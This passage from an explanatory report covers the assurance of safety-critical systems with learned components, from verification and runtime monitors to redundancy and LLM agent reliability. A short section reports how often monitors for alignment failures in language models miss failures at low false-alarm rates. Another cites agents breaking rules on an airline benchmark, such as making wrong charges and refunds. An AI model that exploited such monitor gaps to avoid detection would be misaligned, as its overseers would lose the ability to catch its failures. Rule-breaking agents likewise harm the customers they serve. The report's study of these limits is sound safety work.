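The verifier may also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94. On a benchmark of small image networks, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the properties for which they could find counterexamples, so the competition could easily have missed false proofs there.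 The organisers want every tool to eventually output its proof in a form that other software can check, which would make bugs in the verifier itself much less important.

### Proofs about the whole control loop

The ACAS Xu proofs concern single advisories. They do not show that an aircraft following a long series of advisories will avoid a collision. Engineers have to include the aircraft's motion in the proof to show that.

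Suppose S is a set of safe states for a car, each a combination of its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The verifier tries to prove that from every state in S, the controller's next action keeps the car in S. If it succeeds, a car that starts in S stays there for a drive of any length, because the same argument applies at every step. No road test can show this. One competition benchmark, cersyve, combines the controller, a model of the motion and the description of S into one network, so that tools can check this property over the entire range of states. Of the benchmark's 12 properties, the best tools proved six and found counterexamples to the other six.

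The drone benchmark uses a related idea from the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Engineers look for a quantity that, like energy, falls at every step until the drone is stable. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 properties and refuted the rest.

Loop proofs are the best answer to the complaint that verified properties are trivial, since a safety engineer would want to require that "the car never leaves the safe set". But the proof depends on the model of the motion. In the drone benchmark, that model is a small network trained to imitate the drone's physics, and it may not cover a strong gust. The proof also assumes that the controller knows the true speed and gap. If a camera supplies them, engineers again face the problem of defining the set of images. Loop proofs are therefore most convincing for controllers with a few directly measured inputs, including the simple controllers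 that engineers keep as a fallback.

### Why the practice belongs to assurance

Verification of this kind extends existing practice in software assurance. According to a draft ISO/IEC specification on AI testing (2025), IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the railway software standard EN 50128 recommend formal methods, meaning mathematical proof techniques, for certain safety-critical systems. The draft describes these methods as a complement to testing. ISO and IEC sent it back to the responsible committee in October 2025.

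Proofs also partly make up for the fact that nobody can trace a learned component's weights to requirements. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed a benchmark on networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Its engineers wrote requirements for how the prediction may change when sensor readings shift. The best tools proved 45 of the 62 properties and found counterexamples to the other 17. A reviewer can use each counterexample as evidence of unintended behaviour.

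Proofs add little to a comparison with human drivers, because nobody can prove a comparable property of a person. A proof also does not give a crash rate, because it does not show how often the car will meet inputs outside X. Waymo's crash record would be equally good evidence without any proofs about its networks. A proof could still rule out a rare and deadly fault that crash statistics would take years to reveal, if someone had thought to specify it.

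## Monitors, fallbacks and redundancy

Few learned components are simple enough for engineers to formally verify the whole control loop, but a simple, proven controller can be used to limit a learned one. The learned component proposes an action, a runtime monitor checks it, and the proven controller takes over as a fallback if the check fails. As long as the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them work, the learned component can make a dangerous mistake without causing an accident.

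Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, and aircraft used similar arrangements before neural networks became common. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. In Auto GCAS, a system on some fighter aircraft, the pilot is the primary controller, and the system takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its fallback is a preset roll and pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

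The standards body ASTM International published a version of the architecture for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard puts a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a "complex function" that conventional methods cannot verify. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites the 2017 edition as an example of industry support for checking systems while they run.

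### One unsafe command, step by step

Suppose a delivery drone with a learned controller may fly only inside a fixed block of airspace. Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of limit as their clearest case, because an ordinary navigation system can check the drone's position and an ordinary guidance system can override the learned controller.

The drone is flying towards the boundary at 20 metres per second, and its fallback slows it by 4 metres per second every second. Stopping from that speed takes 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the switch and motors take another 0.3 seconds to respond. During those 0.4 seconds, the learned controller could still be accelerating the drone by at most 5 metres per second every second. In the worst case, the drone covers 8.4 metres, reaches 22 metres per second and then needs 60.5 metres to stop. With 3 metres added for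 error in the measured position, the monitor must switch to the fallback if less than 71.9 metres remain.

When the drone is 75 metres from the boundary, the learned controller commands full acceleration straight ahead. The monitor allows it, because it requires only 71.9 metres at the drone's current speed. A tenth of a second later, the drone is 73 metres away and flying at 20.5 metres per second. The monitor requires 74.9 metres at that speed, so it rejects the command and switches to the fallback. The drone keeps gaining speed for another 0.3 seconds, then slows and stops about 6 metres short of the boundary.

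A simpler monitor might compare the remaining distance only with the stopping distance at the current speed. It would have switched half a second later, and the drone would have stopped about 20 metres outside the boundary.

The fallback's recovery region is the set of states from which it can still keep the drone inside the boundary, and the monitor switches to the fallback at the edge of that region. Developers calculate the region using only one fact about the learned controller, a limit on how hard it can accelerate, so they can retrain the controller without repeating the proof. The calculation does depend on their model of the drone. If a tailwind reduced the braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, stopping from 22 metres per second would take 81 metres instead of 60.5. Developers therefore have to design the monitor for the worst wind in which the drone may fly.

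Sometimes engineers cannot prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The system keeps a complete escape manoeuvre that has already passed a check, and follows it if the next proposal fails its own check. In the paper's case study of groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. That proof also depends on the model of how the aircraft move.

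### Checking outputs and checking inputs

The drone's monitor checks an output against a physical limit. A car's monitor can similarly reject a steering command that would exceed the tyres' grip, or a reported position that puts a pedestrian 30 metres from where she was a thirtieth of a second earlier. Other output checks use rules, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for keeping a car out of dangerous situations.

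Engineers can verify physical plausibility checks by conventional methods, but these checks miss any error that looks plausible. An empty road is physically possible, so checking against the laws of motion cannot show that a detector has missed a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, whose rules rely on the same representation of the surroundings as the driving software and so cannot protect a pedestrian missing from it.

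The other kind of monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, checks whether an input resembles the training data. One common method records the average and spread of the values that a network computes in its last layers over the training images, then measures how far a new image's values lie from that average. For a single value, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average, and the Mahalanobis distance extends it to many values by accounting for correlations between them. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance passes a threshold.

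The scores a monitor gives to familiar and unfamiliar inputs usually overlap. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A randomly chosen unfamiliar image then outscores a randomly chosen familiar one 92 per cent of the time, a figure that researchers often report as the AUROC. Even with an AUROC this high, if engineers can accept false alarms on only 1 per cent of familiar images, they have to set the threshold at 2.33, and the monitor misses 63 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

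Experiments show the same effect. *RAPT* (2026) tested monitors on simulated humanoid robots and allowed false alarms in only 0.5 per cent of episodes. Several had separated normal from abnormal behaviour reasonably well overall, but struggled to detect the abnormal cases under that limit. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) gives detailed figures for language models. Its basic monitor is a second model that looks for bad behaviour, and the researchers added checks for unfamiliar text. The table gives the share of failures that each version caught:

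| Monitor | 0.5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With a Mahalanobis check | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| With Mahalanobis and a check for improbable text | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best version missed 55 per cent of the failures. These results are for text, and a monitor for camera images could do better or worse. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust any monitor whose developer reports only an AUROC.

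The standard threshold figure is ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses "FPR95" for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor misses when it accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses a nearly identical label for the share of normal inputs that set off a false alarm when the monitor catches 95 per cent of abnormal ones.

### Conformal prediction

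Conformal prediction gives a learned component's output an error margin that holds with a stated probability, without any assumption about how the network works. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. The developers take n images that they did not use in training, and record how far each estimate is from the true distance. This is the calibration step. To be right with probability 1 − α, they sort the n errors and take the one at position k, rounded up to a whole number:

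k = (n + 1)(1 − α)

With 19 calibration images and α at 10 per cent, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 2.4 metres, the component reports every estimate with a margin of 2.4 metres on either side, so an estimate of 40 metres becomes 37.6 to 42.4 metres.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 19 calibration images, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th among the 20 errors, ordered from smallest to largest. In the first 18 ranks, it is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error, so the interval contains the true distance with probability 18/20, or 90 per cent.

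That 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With only 19 images, there is about one chance in 12 that the margin covers less than 80 per cent of new cases, so they would normally use many more. The 90 per cent is also an average over conditions. If one image in ten shows rain, the margin could cover 95 per cent of cases in dry weather and 45 per cent in rain, and still reach 90 per cent overall. Very high probabilities need very large calibration sets, with at least 99,999 images for a margin that holds 99.999 per cent of the time.

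The guarantee fails when conditions shift. If fog doubles every error, the 2.4-metre margin covers only cases where the clear-air error would have been below 1.2 metres. If 12 of the 19 calibration errors were that small, coverage falls to about 60 per cent. The component still reports a margin of 2.4 metres, and its calculation gives no sign of the change.

Developers also use the method to set a monitor's threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots, with α controlling how often the monitor interrupts a run that would have succeeded. Calibrating on successful runs limits these false alarms but not missed failures.

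### When failure rates can be multiplied

Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 demands and its monitor misses one failure in 100. Multiplying the two gives one undetected failure in 100,000 demands. This is correct only if the monitor is no worse on the component's own failures than on the cases used to test it. The general formula is:

P(undetected failure) = P(component fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the component has failed)

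Testers may have measured the monitor on smeared lenses and heavy fog, where it does well. But if the detector mostly fails on people in dark clothes at dusk, in images that look ordinary, the monitor might miss one in five of the actual failures. That would leave 20 undetected failures in 100,000 demands, 20 times the number calculated by multiplication. If the fallback also fails in one of every 100 emergencies, the total rises to about 21 in 100,000.

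The same multiplication makes redundancy attractive. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for a car with two separate sensing channels, each able to keep the car safe if the other fails. If the channels fail independently, each with probability p, both fail together with probability p². Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) show in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that this would also reduce the testing needed. Demonstrating a joint failure rate below one in a million normally takes 3 million demands without a failure, but with two independent channels, about 3,700 for each would be enough.

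Before relying on redundancy, someone has to establish that the channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the lowest failure rates. Checking that two channels almost never fail together requires the same long test that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

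### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence used hand-written programs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million random cases.

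Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student checked for 0 and forgot 180. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others, so professionals might not have done better. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that redundant programs are useless.

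In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages with models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases; if failures were independent, the expected number would be 115. Many agents had made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

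Ron and colleagues also measured how much voting helps. Single programs failed on 387 cases on average, while groups of three that followed the majority failed on 131. That two-thirds reduction is worthwhile, but the groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. Voting removed the isolated mistakes but not the one that programs shared. The worst program failed on 10,469 cases and the worst group on 419.

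### Shared errors among learned components

Learned components have further reasons to fail together, because developers often train them on similar data and some images are hard for any network. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several object detectors on the same images from a driving simulator. One detector was wrong on 19.4 per cent of objects, counting misses and false detections. When the researchers added a detector of a different design, both were wrong on 9.6 per cent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most about 3.4 per cent. With five detectors, all five were wrong on 4.4 per cent.

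Those figures are the best that any voting rule could achieve, and real rules did much worse. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588, and the best vote among groups of up to five detectors reached 0.609. Combining similar designs helped least, and two detectors from the same family were both wrong on about 15 per cent of objects.

Gottschalk and colleagues tried to make networks fail independently. Even with separate training data and different designs, the networks' errors had a correlation close to 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. At that correlation, two networks that each fail on 10 in 10,000 images fail together on about six, so the second network removes only 40 per cent of the failures. Training the networks to differ reduced the average correlation to zero but made each network less accurate. The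 study used small images from academic datasets, and the correlation could differ for a car's cameras.

Giving each network a different sensor reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to achieve the hoped-for saving in tests. Using different sensors is sensible because sunlight that blinds a camera does not affect radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software faults such as frozen or delayed images can corrupt sensor data before the car combines it, and that the usual methods of combining it assume independent faults.

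More accurate models may share more errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, including those from different companies.

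### What false alarms cost

A monitor that raised an alarm all the time would catch every failure, but the system would never do its job. If a car's camera takes 30 images a second and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of them, the driver would get 18 false alarms a minute. To limit false alarms to one in ten hours of driving, the monitor could raise them on only about one image in a million. With its threshold set for that rate, the monitor in the bell-curve example would catch only 0.3 per cent of unfamiliar images.

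Developers can make a monitor wait for several suspicious images in a row before it raises an alarm, which removes brief false alarms but uses up time that the fallback may need. Reported detection times therefore need careful interpretation. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages detection time only over the failures that the monitor detects, so a monitor that caught one obvious failure immediately and missed all the others would score very well on this measure.

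False alarms can also cause accidents, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. A component that fails once in 1,000 demands would fail about 100 times in 100,000. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of correct outputs would catch 80 of these failures, miss 20 and raise 999 false alarms, so 93 per cent of its interventions would be unnecessary. If every missed failure and one in 100 interventions caused a crash, there would be about 31 crashes, compared with 100 without the monitor. If one in ten interventions caused a crash, there would be about 128, and the car would be safer without the monitor.

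The learned component may also have to drive differently to avoid triggering the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car that correctly identifies a safe manoeuvre but must choose a worse one because the first would trigger the emergency system.

### People as the fallback

Many systems hand over to a person when the automation reaches its limits. People can handle situations that no simple controller could, but they need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 miles per hour in the absence of an emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a typical time of about 4.5 seconds, or 6 for people who had been reading. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 190 metres in 6 seconds.

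*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and slower when they were holding a phone or looking at another task. An average is a poor basis for a safety calculation because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Drivers may also take the wheel before they understand what is happening. UN Regulation 157 on lane-keeping systems generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. That works for the end of a motorway, which the car can detect in advance, but not for a pedestrian whom the detector has just missed.

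Simulators probably make people's responses look better than they would be in practice, since participants know that something is going to happen. Uber's safety driver was looking at her phone, and even in a simulator Boeing's test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS. A person is a much better fallback when they don't have to act within seconds. If an eye-screening program cannot use a photograph, the clinic can refer the patient to a specialist and lose only some time and money.

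### Bloomfield and Rushby's case, and where it is weakest

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should trust the learned component as little as possible and rely on the system around it. They reason that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Engineers also need confidence that the design has few or no faults, which requires understanding how it works, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough. The alternative "trustworthiness" approach tries to assure the learned component itself through careful training and examination. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this good practice, but not enough to justify strong confidence.

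One proposal for cars uses layers like those in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits and a third shuts it down. The main driving system would use learned components. A second system, also learned but with its own perception, would treat everything in the road as an object to avoid. A conventional emergency system would brake if both failed. For example, the main system might recognise a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency system would detect an unknown obstacle and brake hard, unless the second system had already changed lanes.

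Shared errors weaken the safety claim less in this design than in one whose claim depends on multiplying failure rates, because safety here depends on the emergency system and the second system only has to make emergency braking rare. The argument is convincing for the drone, whose monitor needs only a position and a speed.

It is weaker for the car, because the emergency system has to find every hazard without using learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this difficulty and describe a choice between simple guards that engineers can verify but that intervene crudely, and learned guards that respond more smoothly but cannot be verified. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at intersections. They suggest using several simple guards,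 each suited to one kind of road, with a reliable detector to choose between them. That detector could be easier to verify than full perception, but developers would still have to show that it is.

A more basic objection is that some systems have no simple safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. A train can wait at a red signal, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is a hazard. San Francisco has reported dozens of cases of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews.

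In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her several yards while pulling over to the side of the road. This manoeuvre was a fallback intended to make the car safe after a crash, but it depended on the software correctly detecting where she was.

An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying and land it, and a ventilator's fallback has to keep the patient breathing. Engineers can often build conventional controllers for these tasks, as aircraft makers have done for decades, but the fallback is then a complex system that needs thorough assurance of its own. Where the task depends on recognising things in camera images, as city driving does, a conventional fallback may not exist.

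Bloomfield and Rushby propose changing the task where possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own closed track. The shuttle would then be much easier to assure, but would no longer serve ordinary streets. They also accept that a system without a verified fallback may generally behave well, although nobody can guarantee it. A driverless city taxi might therefore crash less often than human drivers do and still fail their test.

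## Components built on large language models

Conventional fallbacks are easiest to build for a component with one narrow task, but large language models handle much broader tasks. Developers train these models to predict the next token in a very large body of text, often with images. An engineer then gives the model a task by writing a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a database, so that it can carry out a task in several steps.

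### How a language model differs from a detector

A language model that reads patients' notes has an operating domain with no clear boundary for a monitor to check, because clinicians can type anything into the notes, including abbreviations, spelling mistakes and two unrelated complaints in one sentence. The developer can restrict the model to certain clinics and patients, but can't divide all possible notes into cells and count the examples in each. The developer of a runway detector, by contrast, can list the distances, altitudes and weather in which it has to work.

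The outputs are as open-ended. An object detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there or put a box in the wrong place. A language model asked about a drug can give the wrong dose, the right dose in the wrong unit, or a correct dose with an invented guideline to support it. Testers can't score such answers by comparing them with a label, so a person or another program has to judge them. Fluent but false output is known as hallucination. It is the subject of the *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*, from the trial programme for medical AI run by the MHRA, the British medicines regulator.

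Language models are also sensitive to wording. A model may respond differently to "no chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain", even though they mean the same to a doctor. It may also respond differently if an engineer rephrases the prompt, so even a small edit to the prompt is in effect a software change.

A product's developer often rents the model from a supplier, which runs it on its own servers, seldom discloses all the training data, and may replace or withdraw the model. The developer then can't carry out most of the data checks that learning assurance requires, and can't confirm that its test cases were absent from the training data.

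Companies are using or testing large language models in medicine, driving and aviation. In 2025 Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had a language model check clinicians' records during patient visits. Waymo said in December 2025 that its driving software includes a model trained with Google's Gemini to help interpret rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. The aviation examples involve support work rather than flight control. Aerospace Testing International reported from an EASA conference that Lufthansa Group had investigated a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) proposes using language models on the many documents involved in certifying an aircraft.

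### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Since a language model's answers can vary from run to run, a single success rate leaves out how repeatable the success is. If a model succeeds on each try with probability p, and the tries are independent, then over k tries:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

probability of success every time = p^k

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k, and the chance that all k tries succeed pass^k. For a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, pass@8 is 99.999999 per cent, while pass^8 is about 43 per cent.

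For safety-critical uses, the relevant figure is nearly always pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. A clinic, for example, can't choose among eight prescriptions after seeing which one worked. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a fair measure of a model's usefulness to a programmer with a good set of tests, who can run the model eight times and keep a version that passes.

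The 43 per cent depends on the assumption of independence. Three models could all average 90 per cent over a large set of tasks and still behave very differently:

| How the average of 90% arises | At least one success in 8 | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds on every task 90% of the time | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| It always succeeds on half the tasks, and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest | Over 99.99% | 58% |
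| It always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

Testing each task once would give a score of about 90 per cent for all three models. The last model is the easiest to use safely, because engineers can look for the tasks on which it fails and avoid using it for them. Restricting the first model's use would not help, because its failures are spread over every task.

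### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measured repeatability directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from an airline's customers. They left out the other 24 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

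The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers then gave them five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a 20 per cent probability, and changed details such as the names and formats of data fields. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result. They calculated twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and with similar use of resources. Robustness covers how well the agent performs when instructions are reworded, tools fail or formats change. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results, and safety covers how often and how badly it breaks rules.

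The central measure of consistency takes the share of runs that succeed on a task, p, and scores the task as:

(2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures only repeatability. With only five runs, the formula also gives unreliable agents scores that are too high on average. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but will average 0.2, because some of its runs will agree by luck.

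Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the instruction. The newest models were only modestly better at handling reworded instructions.

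Other measures improved more. Recent models gave confidence figures that were closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, their confidence figures were no better than those of earlier models at distinguishing successes from failures, and some of the latest models did worse. A clinic that wanted to send only doubtful cases to a doctor would need a model that could make this distinction. The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

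Reliability therefore rose with capability, but slowly and unevenly. The size of the gap between them depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues calculated the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Only a ninth of the score measures whether an agent repeats the same outcome. Another ninth measures whether it takes similar steps across runs, so an agent that reaches the correct answer by two different routes loses points. The researchers acknowledge that such choices are subjective. They left safety out of the average because averaging would hide rare but severe violations.

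The samples are also far too small to support any safety claim. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if an agent had succeeded on all of them and the runs had been independent, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 43.

### What METR's task lengths say about reliability

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50 per cent. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tested in November 2025 on METR's original suite, the 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes.

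A simple model of failure predicts a much smaller gap. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t, with a 50 per cent horizon of h, is then:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives a formula that predicts an 80 per cent success rate at 0.32h, where h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For Opus 4.5, h is 289 minutes, so the predicted 80 per cent horizon is about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27 minutes. The formula also predicts 94 per cent success on 27-minute tasks, so the agent failed there about three times as often as predicted. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fit the formula much better. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives its 50 and 80 per cent horizons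 as about 55 and 20 minutes, and the formula predicts 18 minutes for the latter.

One explanation is that human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Some 27-minute tasks may need a skill that the agent lacks, and it will fail those however short they are. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A horizon in that range, such as the 27-minute figure, is therefore hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in the success rate could move it by many minutes.

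Another possibility is that mistakes are more likely early in a task, when the agent has to choose an approach. Ord argued in February 2026 that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. But a curve fitted to average success rates can't separate this explanation from the first one. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), these failure rates can be identified from repeated runs but not from horizon curves.

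Two agents can have the same METR time horizon but differ in how consistently they repeat a success. One might succeed 80 per cent of the time on every 27-minute task, while the other always succeeds on 80 per cent of those tasks and fails on the rest. The first would complete a given task eight times in a row only 17 per cent of the time.

Extrapolating to higher reliability makes the uncertainty worse. The second column below uses a constant failure rate, and the third uses the type of curve that METR fits, drawn through both of its figures for Opus 4.5:

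| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The two 99 per cent figures differ by a factor of almost 40, and neither was measured. METR's horizons are therefore a poor basis for claims about safety-critical reliability. Even an 80 per cent success rate means one failure in five tries, whereas the least strict grade in IEC 61508 allows one dangerous failure in ten demands, though not every failed software task would be dangerous.

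Newer models have much longer horizons. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR used a revised task suite and put the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May it had measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of the 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months. These results show that agents are completing longer tasks, but they don't show how often agents fail on short tasks where a failure would matter.

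### Clinicians with and without a language model in Nairobi

The Penda Health study compared clinicians using a language model with clinicians working without one. Its tool, AI Consult, sent the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever a clinician finished an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication. The model returned green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could open, or red for a warning the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician made every decision.

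Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report on 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half the clinicians had the tool. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the written records of visits from both groups:

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits per error prevented | Approximate error rate without the tool | Approximate error rate with the tool |
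|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. They show a worthwhile improvement, but the physicians still found treatment errors in nearly half of the visits with the tool. Clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya, have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The tool might help more highly trained doctors less.

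The study leaves open whether the tool improved patients' health. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, a study would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, and this one had too few visits for that.

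The physicians judged written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the reduction in errors may reflect better notes instead of better care, especially for history-taking. The study compared two groups of clinicians, so its precision depends on the number of clinicians, which was 106, as well as on the thousands of visits. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, although outside physicians did the rating.

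Language models' ratings of the same kind of records showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did. Treatment errors fell by 22 per cent in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 13 per cent in the physicians'. This is a good reason to be cautious about results that rely on a model as the judge, including the safety measures in the Princeton study.

Korom and colleagues found no patient safety report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but such reports depend on someone noticing the harm and its cause. Penda's quality team had audited 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, unsafe advice could still have occurred in up to about 3 per cent of cases. Penda records over 1,000 visits a day, so a 3 per cent rate would mean unsafe advice in about 30 visits a day.

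### How engineers limit what a language model can do

Developers can ask the supplier for a fixed, dated version of the model, or run a model with published weights on their own computers. Either choice prevents unannounced changes, though a fixed version can still give varying answers, and suppliers eventually retire old versions. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy, for better performance or lower cost. But the study tested GPT-4o with Penda's prompt. A replacement that scores higher on medical questions could still issue red warnings at different moments, so it would need a new evaluation.

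A prompt can contain safety requirements that an engineer would normally express in code. Penda set the threshold for red warnings by adding examples to the prompt, including one so that missing vital signs would trigger a warning. In early tests the tool gave too many warnings about incomplete histories, and Penda had to relax that threshold. Even so, the tool's first output was red in 45 per cent of visits at the start of the study and 35 per cent by the end. Korom and colleagues attribute the fall to clinicians learning to avoid the warnings.

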